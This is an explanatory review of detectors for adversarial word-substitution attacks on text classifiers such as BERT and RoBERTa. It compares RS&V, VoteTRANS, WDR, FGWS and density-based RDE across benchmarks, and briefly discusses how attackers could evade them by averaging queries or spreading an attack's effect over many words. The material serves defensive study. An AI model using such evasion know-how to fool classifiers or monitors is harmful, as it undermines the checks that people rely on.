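In one of RS&V's copies, the random substitutions happened to restore two of the original words, "features" and "flaw". They also turned "puts users at risk" into the nonsensical "blue users at risk". The vote still resulted in "Sci/Tech", with 93.6% confidence.

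The logits below are invented, and use five copies and two classes to show how the vote works.

| Copy | World | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Total | 7.1 | 12.2 |

"World" has the higher logit in three of the five copies, but "Sci/Tech" has the higher total, so RS&V chooses "Sci/Tech". Adding up logits gives more weight to the copies on which the model is confident. The model labelled the text itself "World", so RS&V flags the text and corrects its label to "Sci/Tech".

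### Results against five attacks

Wang and colleagues used AG News, IMDb and Yahoo! Answers (short texts on ten topics). They attacked 1,000 texts from each with PWWS, TextFooler, Genetic, PSO (which takes its substitute words from HowNet) and HLA (which uses only the predicted labels). The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Dataset | Target model | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with FGWS | Accuracy with RS&V | FGWS: F1 | RS&V: F1 |
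|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | CNN | 36.8% | 77.1% | 86.0% | 84.4 | 93.2 |
| AG News | BERT | 65.2% | 88.4% | 91.7% | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 72.2% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 83.1 | 91.6 |
| IMDb | CNN | 5.7% | 68.9% | 80.3% | 86.3 | 94.5 |
| IMDb | BERT | 14.6% | 82.0% | 88.7% | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 22.3% | 83.7% | 90.3% | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 4.2% | 45.6% | 62.5% | 78.6 | 92.8 |
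| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 15.5% | 63.8% | 69.5% | 88.8 | 93.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers | RoBERTa | 26.0% | 64.7% | 67.7% | 87.7 | 89.8 |

(Wang and colleagues print 92.8% for RS&V's accuracy with BERT on AG News, but their five individual results average 91.7%.)

RS&V had a higher F1 than FGWS in all 45 tests, though by less than one point in a few. None of the five attacks gets its replacement words from a masked language model, so the comparison leaves out BAE, the kind of attack FGWS detects worst.

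RS&V changed accuracy on clean text by between -0.9 and +1.3 points. These figures are a poor guide to false alarms. RS&V can raise accuracy on clean text only by changing predicted labels, and it flags every text whose label it changes. The gain of 1.3 points came with RoBERTa on Yahoo! Answers, so RS&V must have flagged at least 1.3% of the clean texts there, and probably many more. RS&V also has no threshold that a defender could raise to get fewer false alarms.

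Wang and colleagues then let the attacks query the CNN with the detector in place, rather than the CNN alone. On AG News, this lowered accuracy under PWWS from 85.1% to 81.4% with RS&V, and from 75.8% to 45.4% with FGWS. They suggest that RS&V's randomness makes it hard to identify which swaps help the attack. An attacker could reduce that noise by averaging over many more queries, but these ordinary attacks were not designed to do so.

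### How many copies, and how many words

With a single copy, RS&V did worst on both clean and attacked texts. Its accuracy rose with more copies and levelled off at about ten.

A simplified calculation, which counts each copy as one vote, shows why. If each copy of an attacked text has a 70% chance of returning to the right label, a majority of 25 copies will be right about 98% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the majority will be right about 15% of the time, which is worse than using one copy. More copies make the result more consistent, but they can't correct the label of a text that stays mislabeled after most of the random changes.

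Replacing more words raised accuracy on attacked texts until p reached 60%, while accuracy on clean texts fell only slightly. All these tests used TextFooler on AG News with the CNN. In the CheckHARD paper, Nguyen-Son and colleagues criticize RS&V's three settings (p, k and the share of protected words) as hard to tune.

### VoteTRANS: one word at a time

*VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the PWWS attack changed "a project to test wireless public transport" to "a project to tryout radiocommunication public transport", and a CNN's label changed from "Sci/Tech" to "Business". Replacing "radiocommunication" with "radio" or "wireless" changes the label back to "Sci/Tech", but replacing "project" with "plan" or "task" leaves it at "Business".

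VoteTRANS looks for a word that behaves like "radiocommunication". It uses the word lists and similarity checks from an existing attack, such as PWWS, and tries every permitted substitute for one word. If most of the resulting texts get a different label from the input, or if the vote is tied, it flags the input and stops. Otherwise it moves to the next word. If no word triggers a flag, it treats the input as clean.

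It compares only predicted labels, so it works with a service that returns no probabilities. It also has no detector to train and no threshold to tune. CheckHARD, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, used a similar test but needed validation texts to set a threshold.

The defender can add a second classifier, called a support model, whose labels also count in the vote. VoteTRANS can then flag a text even if no substitution changes either model's label. For example, if the target model labels every altered version "Business" and the support model labels every one "Sci/Tech", the vote is tied and the text is flagged. Part of the benefit therefore comes from using a classifier that the attacker didn't target. For PWWS attacks on the CNN with AG News, VoteTRANS scored an F1 of 95.2 without a support model and 96.5 with RoBERTa as support, so the target model's response to substitutions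 accounted for most of the performance there.

The next table shows results for DistilBERT as the target, with RoBERTa as support and PWWS's word lists throughout. Each test had equal numbers of attacked and clean texts, so the false positive rate f can be calculated from F1, written as a fraction, and the share of attacked texts caught, t: f = 2t/F1 − 1 − t.

| Dataset | Attack | F1 | Share caught | Implied false positive rate |
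|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS | 96.9 | 98.4% | 5% |
| AG News | PWWS | 95.3 | 97.6% | 7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 83.8 | 88.0% | 22% |
| IMDb | BAE | 96.3 | 99.2% | 7% |
| AG News | BAE | 85.3 | 92.8% | 25% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 65.5 | 60.8% | 25% |

VoteTRANS had a higher F1 than FGWS in all six tests, by 5 to 7 points against PWWS and 30 to 36 points against BAE. However, it flags more than a fifth of clean texts on short reviews. Using BAE's own word lists raises its F1 against BAE on those reviews from 65.5 to 79.1, so it helps to know which attack to expect. Nguyen-Son and colleagues did not compare VoteTRANS with RS&V.

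### The cost in queries

With PWWS's lists and one support model, VoteTRANS needed an average of 216 predictions for an AG News text and 1,151 for an IMDb review, counting both models. Zhu and colleagues left it out of their main comparison of detectors because it needed so many predictions.

Those averages come from tests in which half the texts were attacked. VoteTRANS stops early on most attacked texts, but it has to check every word of a text before passing it as clean. Clean IMDb reviews took about twice the average time, so a service that receives mostly clean reviews can expect roughly 2,000 predictions per review.

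Checking only the most important words, 12% of them on AG News and 5% on IMDb, reduced the average number of predictions to 32 and 61, while F1 was still 93.9 and 94.7. However, ranking the words by importance takes about one query per word, and an average IMDb review in these tests had 242 words, so the figure of 61 can't include the ranking. The ranking also uses the model's probabilities, so a defender who sees only labels can't reduce the number of predictions this way.

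### Signature or fragility?

Both methods measure how easily the label changes, not whether a word is rare or awkward, and several results suggest that the choice of replacement words is secondary. Wang and colleagues recovered half of the attacked texts using a meaningless marker as the replacement. In *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) used no synonyms and instead took a vote over random samples of each text. This cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDb from 99% to 6%, even when the attacker used the same defence. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) averaged a model's confidence over 100 randomly masked copies of each text, and that score alone separated TextFooler attacks from clean AG News texts with an AUC of 0.983.

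Adversarial images are fragile in the same way. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, attacked adversarial images a second time until the label changed again. The new label was the original, correct one in at least 91% of cases for each of seven attacks on three datasets. Their method uses the model's internals to choose the direction in which to change the image, so it is more precise than random replacement.

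The false positives in the VoteTRANS table also suggest fragility. On AG News, VoteTRANS flagged 7% of clean texts in the PWWS test and 25% in the BAE test. The clean texts in each test were the originals of successful attacks, and BAE succeeds on few AG News texts. The BAE test therefore probably contains the clean texts whose labels are easiest to change, and VoteTRANS mistakes many of them for attacks.

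DistilBERT correctly rated the film review "your children will be occupied for 72 minutes" negative, but 29 of 39 one-word replacements changed the label to positive. The PWWS attack changed "children" to "child", after which only 1 of 42 replacements changed the label. This reverses the usual pattern, in which adversarial text changes label more easily than clean text. Nguyen-Son and colleagues trace 40.7% of VoteTRANS's errors on short reviews to clean texts whose labels change as easily as this review's.

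Clean texts that the model misclassifies behave in the same way, according to the CheckHARD paper. A flag from either method is therefore a good reason to doubt the label, but weaker evidence that someone attacked the text.

The label does tend to be most sensitive to the words the attacker changed. CheckHARD ranks words by how often replacing them changes the label. In PWWS attacks on a CNN with IMDb, 79.2% of its top-ranked words were ones the attacker had inserted, compared with 1.7% for a random guess. Replacing one word at a time can therefore locate a substitution, but only while the wrong label depends on a single word. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues kept PWWS running until the CNN was at least 90% confident in the wrong AG News label, VoteTRANS's F1 fell to 79.2, in a test with only 19 attacked texts.

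## Removing one word at a time and reading the classifier's reaction

The detector from Mosca and colleagues needs no synonyms, unlike RS&V and VoteTRANS, which substitute them for the words they test. It hides one word at a time, measures how strongly the target model still predicts its original label, and passes the full list of measurements to a second classifier trained to recognise attacks. The researchers call each measurement a word-level differential reaction (WDR), and later papers use the same name for the detector.

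An attack that changes as few words as possible needs each change to have a large effect, so the inserted words should influence the classifier's decision more than words in ordinary writing do.

### The score

Let y* be the label that the target model gives to the text x, and let f(x)_y be its logit for class y. Write x∖xᵢ for the text with the word xᵢ replaced by an "unknown" marker. Then

WDR(xᵢ, f) = f(x∖xᵢ)_y* − max f(x∖xᵢ)_y, taking the maximum over all classes y other than y*

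The score is the classifier's output for the original label minus its highest output for any other class, computed with xᵢ hidden. A negative score means that another class now has a higher output than the original label. Because the formula uses only the highest of the other classes' outputs, each word gets a single number regardless of how many classes there are. A detector trained on a four-topic news classifier can therefore run on a two-label review classifier.

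Mosca and colleagues illustrate this with a film review that includes the phrases "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the model's label went from negative to positive.

| Version | Hidden word | Logit for negative | Logit for positive | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 3.44 | -3.46 | 6.89 |
| Original | worst | 1.68 | -1.75 | 3.43 |
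| Original | sick | 3.34 | -3.42 | 6.76 |
| Original | absolutely | 3.40 | -3.45 | 6.86 |
| Attacked | none | -1.85 | 2.17 | 4.02 |
| Attacked | tough | 2.14 | -1.50 | -3.64 |
| Attacked | silly | 1.38 | -1.37 | -2.75 |
| Attacked | absolutely | -0.31 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

(Some scores differ by 0.01 from the logits shown because of rounding.)

The model labels the attacked review positive, so the score for "tough" is the positive logit minus the negative one, which is -1.50 − 2.14 = -3.64. Hiding "tough" lowers the probability of "positive" from 98% to under 3%. In the original review, hiding "worst" halves the margin but doesn't change the label.

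The attack didn't change the word "absolutely", yet hiding it cuts the margin from 4.02 to 0.79 in the attacked review, compared with a difference of 0.03 in the original. WDR therefore reflects the general fragility of attacked texts as well as the influence of the inserted words.

Despite its name, the score is the margin that remains after a word is removed, not the change in the margin. If the model has low confidence on a clean text, every word in that text gets a low score, even if no single word has much influence, so such texts are likely to cause false alarms.

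A defender can use probabilities instead of logits, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A service that returns only labels doesn't provide enough information to calculate this difference.

### Sorting, padding and training

A classifier needs its inputs in a fixed arrangement, but an attack can change any word. In the example, "tough" is the fifth word of the review and "silly" is the twenty-sixth. If the scores stayed in the order of the text, the detector would have to learn separately what a negative score means in each position. Mosca and colleagues explained in their conference talk that they sort the scores in ascending order so that the pattern shows up whichever words the attack replaced. Sorting always puts the suspicious values first, so the four scores they print for the attacked review begin -3.64, -2.75, 0.79.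 They also pad the list with zeros so that every text has the same number of scores.

*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how much sorting a similar list of margins improves detection. With a small neural network as the detector, sorting raised F1 from 86.6 to 94.6 against PWWS attacks on BERT with IMDb. With XGBoost, the tree-based method that Mosca and colleagues use, F1 rose from 92.9 to 95.3. On AG News, where texts are about a fifth as long, sorting changed F1 by less than three points and lowered it in two of sixteen tests.

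XGBoost builds a sequence of small decision trees, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the scores, such as whether the lowest one is below some value, and raises or lowers a running total based on the results. The detector has 29 trees that apply at most three tests each, so classifying a text takes at most 87 comparisons. The detector then converts the total to a probability and flags the text if the probability exceeds 0.5.

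Mosca and colleagues trained the detector on 3,000 IMDb reviews, half clean and half altered by PWWS to fool DistilBERT. They tried five other kinds of classifier on the same task, and all six scored between 90.4 and 92.4, with XGBoost highest. The choice of classifier matters little once the word-removal scores are available.

Training may not matter much either. On AG News, Zhang and colleagues tested a much simpler rule, which hides each word in turn and flags the text if the label stays the same too rarely. It had a higher F1 than WDR in 10 of 16 tests, although WDR did better in all four tests with BERT as the target model. Their full method, MLMD, also uses a masked language model to generate three replacements for each hidden word before running the target model. This raised F1 in 15 of the 16 tests, usually by one to five points.

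### The transfer tests

Mosca and colleagues trained two detectors, one on the IMDb reviews described above and the other on 2,400 AG News texts. In both training sets, the only attack was PWWS and the only target model was DistilBERT. They then tested each detector, without retraining, on other attacks, datasets and target models. IGA is a later version of the Genetic attack.

Nearly every test set had 250 clean and 250 attacked texts. The WDR figures are averages over 30 random selections of training data, and the share of attacks caught is in brackets.

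| Target model | Dataset | Attack | WDR trained on IMDb: F1 | WDR trained on AG News: F1 | FGWS: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | IMDb | PWWS | 92.1 (94.2%) | 91.4 (93.0%) | 89.5 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 (97.3%) | – | 86.0 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | IGA | 88.5 (95.5%) | – | 83.8 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | BAE | 88.0 (96.3%) | 88.1 (97.0%) | 65.6 |
| BERT | IMDb | PWWS | 92.4 (92.5%) | – | 89.8 |
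| CNN | IMDb | PWWS | 84.3 (90.0%) | – | 86.3 |
| LSTM | IMDb | PWWS | 84.1 (86.8%) | – | 80.0 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | PWWS | 93.1 (96.1%) | 93.6 (94.8%) | 89.5 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | TextFooler | – | 95.7 (97.3%) | 87.0 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | IGA | – | 86.7 (93.6%) | 68.6 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | BAE | 81.0 (95.4%) | 86.4 (94.5%) | 55.8 |
| BERT | AG News | PWWS | – | 92.5 (93.0%) | 88.7 |
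| CNN | AG News | PWWS | – | 91.1 (91.2%) | 90.6 |
| LSTM | AG News | PWWS | – | 94.0 (94.2%) | 88.9 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 74.1 (85.1%) | 75.8 (78.5%) | 78.9 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | IGA | 70.4 (90.2%) | 73.7 (85.4%) | 68.1 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 68.5 (82.2%) | 71.0 (75.2%) | 29.4 |
| BERT | Yelp | PWWS | 89.4 (85.3%) | 86.2 (77.2%) | 91.2 |
| BERT | Yelp | TextFooler | 95.9 (97.5%) | 95.4 (94.7%) | 90.5 |

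The F1 scores for WDR and FGWS don't seem to measure quite the same thing. WDR's F1 averages one score for recognising attacked texts and another for recognising clean texts. Mosca and colleagues don't state this in their tables, but they list the detection rates for both classes at four thresholds, and only this average reproduces their F1. The FGWS scores appear to cover attacked texts only. If its F1 of 29.4 were a two-class average, FGWS would have flagged about 59% of clean Rotten Tomatoes reviews in that test while catching 18.5% of the attacks.

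Converting FGWS's 29.4 to a two-class average raises it to about 49, which cuts WDR's lead on BAE attacks against these reviews from 39 points to 20. WDR still has a clear lead on BAE in every test. But on IGA attacks against the same reviews, FGWS's converted score is about 73, which is higher than the score of the WDR detector trained on IMDb and level with that of the one trained on AG News.

The two-class average F1 can also be used to estimate the false positive rate. In a balanced test it is close to accuracy, so the false positive rate is roughly 1 + t − 2·F1, where t is the share of adversarial texts caught and both t and F1 are fractions. For PWWS on IMDb this gives 1 + 0.942 − 1.842, or about 10%.

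### Transfer to other attacks

If only the attack changes, WDR trained on IMDb scores 94.2 against TextFooler, 88.5 against IGA and 88.0 against BAE, compared with 92.1 against the PWWS attacks it learned from. The pattern on AG News is the same. The lower scores come from false alarms, which rise from about 10% of clean reviews to about 20%, and not from missed attacks. On IMDb, WDR catches a larger share of BAE's attacks (96.3%) than of PWWS's (94.2%).

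That is surprising, because clean IMDb reviews are the same kind of text whatever the attack. The likely cause is the same as for VoteTRANS's false positives. The clean texts in each test are the originals of successful attacks, and the classifier was probably already unsure about the ones BAE can alter. Such texts have low WDR scores, so the drop from 92.1 to 88.0 probably understates how well WDR transfers to BAE.

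The selection of clean texts may also explain why TextFooler, the stronger attack, is easier to detect. TextFooler succeeds on nearly every text, so the clean half of its test consists mostly of ordinary reviews with secure labels, and the implied false positive rate is only about 9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that TextFooler's careful substitutions leave its texts close to the decision boundary, where hiding a word easily undoes the attack. But PWWS also stops as soon as the label flips, so its texts should be close to the boundary too.

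In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) write that detectors based on a model's outputs often overfit to particular attacks, and cite WDR as their example. They did not run WDR themselves, and the transfer tests don't support their description of it.

Zhu and colleagues retested WDR on BERT classifiers for AG News, IMDb and Yelp. Its AUC was between 95.3% and 97.5% against PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and TF-adj. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught between 91.4% and 96.6% of BAE attacks, depending on the dataset.

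WDR also works to some extent on misspellings, a question Mosca and colleagues had left open. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on DeepWordBug attacks against BERT, it scored 90.3 on AG News and 90.9 on IMDb, about five points lower than on PWWS. A misspelling that changes the label also has an outsized influence on the classifier's decision, and WDR can measure that influence without a synonym for the misspelled word.

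### Transfer to other datasets and target models

Detectors transfer between IMDb and AG News with almost no loss in score. The detector trained on IMDb scores 93.1 on AG News, against 93.6 for the one trained on AG News. The detector trained on AG News scores 91.4 on IMDb, against 92.1 for the one trained on IMDb. The two datasets differ in subject, number of classes and average length (215 words against 43), so the detector can't be relying on any of these.

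Both detectors fail on Rotten Tomatoes, where their scores range from 68.5 to 75.8. They still catch 75% to 90% of the attacks, but they flag between a quarter and a half of the clean reviews.

On Yelp, the detector trained on AG News catches only 77.2% of PWWS attacks, with a false positive rate of about 5%. Its cut-off is probably too strict for Yelp, and if so, a lower one would catch many of the missed attacks. In the retest by Zhu and colleagues, WDR caught 94.5% of PWWS attacks on Yelp at a false positive rate of 10%. Changing the cut-off can't help as much on Rotten Tomatoes, because the clean and attacked reviews there have similar scores.

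Results for other target models are mixed. Both detectors work about as well on BERT as on DistilBERT. The AG News detector also transfers well to the CNN and the LSTM, but the IMDb detector loses about eight points on each. This may be because a decision tree compares scores with fixed values, while different networks produce logits on different scales. However, Zhang and colleagues, who tuned WDR to get its best results, found almost the same F1 on IMDb for the CNN (85.1) and the LSTM (84.3), and an even lower score (80.7) for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Attacks on those models may instead be harder to tell from clean reviews.

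### Why short texts are harder

Mosca and colleagues attribute the decline on Rotten Tomatoes to how short the reviews are. A review of about 20 words may have only one or two words that express an opinion, and these influence the classifier's decision as much as an attacker's substitutes do. If "charming" is almost the only opinion word in a clean review, hiding it leaves the model with almost no evidence, and the label may flip. A long review usually repeats its opinion in several places, so hiding any one word doesn't change the label.

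Padding is a less likely cause. A short review fills most of the detector's input with zeros, which rarely happens when the detector is trained on long reviews. But the same detector works well on AG News, where the texts are also much shorter than IMDb reviews, and the detector trained on AG News does little better on Rotten Tomatoes.

Neither detector was trained on Rotten Tomatoes, so these tests can't fully distinguish a failure to transfer from a limit of the method. Other results suggest the method itself is limited. MLMD also hides one word at a time, and against TextFooler it scored between 4 and 11 points lower on SST-2 than on IMDb, depending on the target model. VoteTRANS, too, raised many false alarms on Rotten Tomatoes.

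### Where FGWS does better

WDR has a higher printed F1 than FGWS in 23 of the 28 tests, though Mosca and colleagues count 22. The five exceptions all involve PWWS attacks: both detectors on Rotten Tomatoes, both on Yelp, and the IMDb detector on the CNN. PWWS suits FGWS best because both rely on WordNet.

Mosca and colleagues report that WDR beats FGWS by an average of nine points. Almost three quarters of that lead comes from the six tests with BAE, the attack that FGWS detects very poorly. On the other 22 tests, the average lead is 3.2 points. For a defender who expects thesaurus-based attacks, that is a small gain for a method that needs many more queries.

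On short reviews, the choice between WDR and FGWS depends on how much false alarms matter. In the PWWS test on Rotten Tomatoes, the WDR detector trained on IMDb caught 85.1% of attacks and flagged about 37% of clean reviews, while FGWS caught 67.8% and flagged about 4%. In a stream of 1,000 such reviews with ten attacks, WDR would catch eight or nine attacks and wrongly flag about 370 reviews. FGWS would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 40.

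Lowering WDR's cut-off has a similar drawback. Mosca and colleagues report that going from 0.5 to 0.15 raises the share of PWWS attacks caught on IMDb from 95.2% to 98.4% and slightly lowers precision and F1. But the false positive rate rises from 10.5% to 17.7%. In batches of 1,000 reviews with ten attacks each, the lower cut-off would catch about one more attack every three batches and add about 70 false alarms to each batch. Mosca and colleagues recommend it only if a missed attack would be disastrous and a false alarm would do little harm.

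### One query per word

WDR runs the target model once for every word, plus once on the full text to find its label. That comes to about 44 queries for an average AG News text and 216 for an average IMDb review. FGWS needs 2, RS&V needs 26, and VoteTRANS needs more than WDR.

In the timing test by Zhu and colleagues, WDR took 384 seconds to process the 2,444 news texts, 43 times as long as the target model alone. An average text has about 43 words, so nearly all of the time is spent on queries. A company that classifies a few thousand reviews a day would hardly notice the delay of about 0.16 seconds per text, but it would matter to a service that charges for each query or has to screen millions of messages.

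The queries don't depend on one another, so a defender who runs the target model can process them in parallel. Zhang and colleagues also suggest hiding several words at a time or testing only selected words, but they did not try either.

### Shapley values and other measures of influence

Hiding one word at a time can miss an attack that inserts two words when either one is enough to keep the wrong label. Hiding either word leaves the other in place, so the label doesn't change and both words look harmless.

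Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, avoid this problem. The Shapley value of a word is the average change in the model's output when that word joins the others, taken over every order in which the words could be added. In the two-word case, count the output as 1 if the wrong label holds and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever word comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of ½, whereas hiding them one at a time gives both 0. However, an exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words, and a text of 43 words has almost nine trillion subsets, so practical tools such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of them. Mosca and colleagues credit Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2020) with using patterns in Shapley values to detect adversarial images,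 and cite that work as a forerunner of their own.

Mosca and colleagues use Shapley values for a different purpose, to find out what their trained detector relies on. They ran SHAP on it and found that the first three scores in the sorted list had the most influence, and that negative scores pushed the verdict towards "attacked". That agrees with their observation that two or three replacements are enough for most attacks. It also suggests that an attacker might respond by spreading the effect over many words so that none stands out. Mosca and colleagues expect detectors like theirs to provoke such attacks, but have not tested WDR against an attacker who knows about it.

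Other detectors measure a word's influence without hiding the word. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients, which measure how fast the model's output changes as a word's vector shifts slightly, so it needs white-box access. It calculates each word's influence in four ways, gives each set of values to its own LSTM, and combines the four results. To see whether the detector works on an unfamiliar attack, the researchers train it on three attacks and test it on a fourth. *Con-Detect* adds up the contributions of all the words in a text, and the total is generally higher for attacked texts than for clean ones. It doesn't need attacked texts for training.

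Shen and colleagues report a higher F1 for TextShield than for WDR in all twelve of their tests, but the lead is doubtful. They say they took WDR's scores from the original paper, yet they list 89.2 for PWWS attacks on BERT with IMDb, where Mosca and colleagues report 92.4. TextShield scored 92.7. On AG News they list 90.1 for WDR instead of 92.5, and TextShield scored 92.2. If the original figures are right, the two detectors perform about equally well against PWWS, and WDR does so without access to the model's internals.

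## The 2022 benchmark of Yoo and colleagues and its density-based detector

FGWS, RS&V and WDR were each tested on attacks generated by their own developers, so their published scores are hard to compare. In 2022 Yoo and colleagues released a shared collection of ready-made attacks for testing detectors. They also introduced robust density estimation (RDE), a detector that uses a text's position in the target model's internal representation. The three earlier detectors need access only to the model's outputs.

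### What the collection contains

The collection covers four attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj), four target models (BERT, RoBERTa, a CNN and an LSTM) and four datasets.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Classes | Median length in words | Test texts | Texts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | film reviews | 2 | 161 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| AG News | news items | 4 | 44 | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| SST-2 | sentences from film reviews | 2 | 16 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
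| Yelp | restaurant reviews | 2 | 152 | 38,000 | 5,000 |

The last column must count attempts, not successes, because it includes every AG News test text and some attacks rarely succeed there. These are the success rates against BERT, with the minimum similarity that each attack requires between the original and altered text:

| Attack | Minimum similarity | IMDb | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
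| TextFooler | 0.84 | 99% | 81% | 96% |
| PWWS | none | 97% | 57% | 87% |
| BAE | 0.94 | 64% | 14% | 61% |
| TF-adj | 0.98 | 11% | 5% | 5% |

At these rates, the 7,600 AG News texts yield only about 360 successful TF-adj attacks on BERT.

Yoo and colleagues generated the attacks in advance because the process is slow. TF-adj took up to 44 hours to attack 5,000 IMDb reviews, or about 32 seconds per review. Since most attempts failed, each successful attack took roughly five minutes of computing.

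TF-adj succeeded in only about 80 of 1,700 attempts on SST-2, too few for a useful test, so Yoo and colleagues left that pairing out. Their own experiments used only BERT and RoBERTa, which gives 32 combinations of dataset, attack and model, or 30 without TF-adj on SST-2.

### Two ways to assemble a test

A detector's test set needs both clean and attacked texts, and Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to choose them.

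- **Separate samples ("Scenario 1").** The researcher draws two sets of texts that don't overlap. One set supplies the clean texts. The researcher attacks the other set and keeps the successes.
- **Same sample ("Scenario 2").** The researcher draws one set, attacks it and keeps the successes. The whole original set serves as the clean texts, so every attacked text appears alongside its original.

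In both designs, the researcher attacks only texts that the target model classifies correctly. If the attacked and clean texts come from separate samples, the researcher can choose their ratio, and Yoo and colleagues aimed for roughly equal numbers. If they come from the same sample, the attack's success rate determines the ratio.

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 IMDb reviews and BERT classifies 919 of them correctly. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of every attack and wrongly flags 10% of clean texts. In the same-sample design, its results would be:

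| Attack | Attacked texts | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 910 | 864 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| BAE | 588 | 559 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| TF-adj | 101 | 96 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but F1 falls because TF-adj supplies so few attacked texts. If r is the number of attacked texts per clean text and t is the share of attacks caught, then at a 10% false positive rate

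F1 = 2tr / (tr + r + 0.1)

In the same-sample design, r equals the target model's accuracy multiplied by the attack's success rate. Setting r to 1 gives the formula for a balanced test.

The design has a large effect on F1. Against TF-adj on IMDb with BERT, RDE caught 98.8% of attacks in both designs, but its F1 was 95.0 with separate samples and 73.7 with the same sample. On AG News its F1 fell from 95.4 to 47.4. The AUC changed by less than one percentage point in each case, so it is safer for comparing results across the two designs.

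Both designs include clean texts regardless of whether an attack can alter them. The main tests of WDR and VoteTRANS instead used only the originals of successful attacks as clean texts. This difference may explain why WDR did about as well against BAE as against PWWS when Zhu and colleagues retested it on this collection.

### How robust density estimation works

RDE learns where clean texts of each class usually lie in the target model's internal representation, and flags texts that lie somewhere unusual.

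1. It runs 8,000 training texts through the target model and records the 768 numbers that represent each text just before the final classification step.
2. It compresses each list to 100 numbers with kernel PCA, a method that keeps the main patterns of variation and discards the rest.
3. For each class, it sets outliers aside and fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread in every direction.
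4. For a new text, it takes the label that the target model assigns and calculates how probable the text's compressed representation z is under that class's Gaussian. It flags the text if the result is below a threshold.

The logarithm of the probability density is

log p(z) = −½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − ½ log det Σ + constant

The first term contains a squared distance from the centre, scaled by the cluster's spread in each direction. Suppose the positive reviews form a cluster with a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 1 in the other. A review 4 units from the centre in the wide direction has a squared distance of (4/5)² = 0.64. A review 3 units away in the narrow direction has a squared distance of (3/1)² = 9. The second review's density is about 65 times lower, although it is nearer the centre.

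If an attack makes the classifier label a negative review as positive, RDE compares that review with genuine positive reviews, most of which lie much further from the decision boundary.

Fitting a Gaussian directly to 768 numbers works badly. Many of the numbers are redundant, so clean texts hardly vary in some directions. Yoo and colleagues found variances as small as 10⁻¹². Because the Gaussian formula divides by the variances, they calculate that an error of 10⁻³ in the estimated centre could grow to the order of 10⁹. In a simulation, errors of 10⁻³ remained even with more than 16,000 samples.

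Ordinary PCA also removes the directions with little variation, but it can only find straight-line patterns, whereas kernel PCA can follow curved ones. On IMDb with BERT, without outlier removal, replacing ordinary PCA with kernel PCA raised the share of PWWS attacks caught from 77.9% to 86.9%.

The outlier step uses the minimum covariance determinant, a statistical method from 1984. It looks for the most compact subset of the training texts and fits the Gaussian to that subset alone. With the default setting and 4,000 texts in a class, the subset contains about 51% of them. The step helped most on SST-2 with RoBERTa, where it raised the share of PWWS attacks caught from 53.1% to 67.7%. On AG News with BERT, it lowered the share from 89.8% to 88.7%.

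Fitting RDE takes about 25 seconds, and checking a text requires only one run of the target model. In the timing test by Zhu and colleagues, RDE took 64 seconds, somewhat less time than FGWS and about a sixth as long as WDR.

### Perplexity as a baseline

Yoo and colleagues also tested a detector that ignores the target model. It uses GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, to measure the text's perplexity. For a text of n words,

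perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the language model gives each word after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The detector flags texts with high perplexity, on the assumption that an attack's substitutes are harder to predict than the words they replace.

An unexpected word isn't necessarily an altered one, though. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The first two are both ordinary sentences, yet their perplexities differ by a factor of 1.7. The paper presents the comparison as a warning against judging how noticeable an attack is by its perplexity, but the same problem affects detection.

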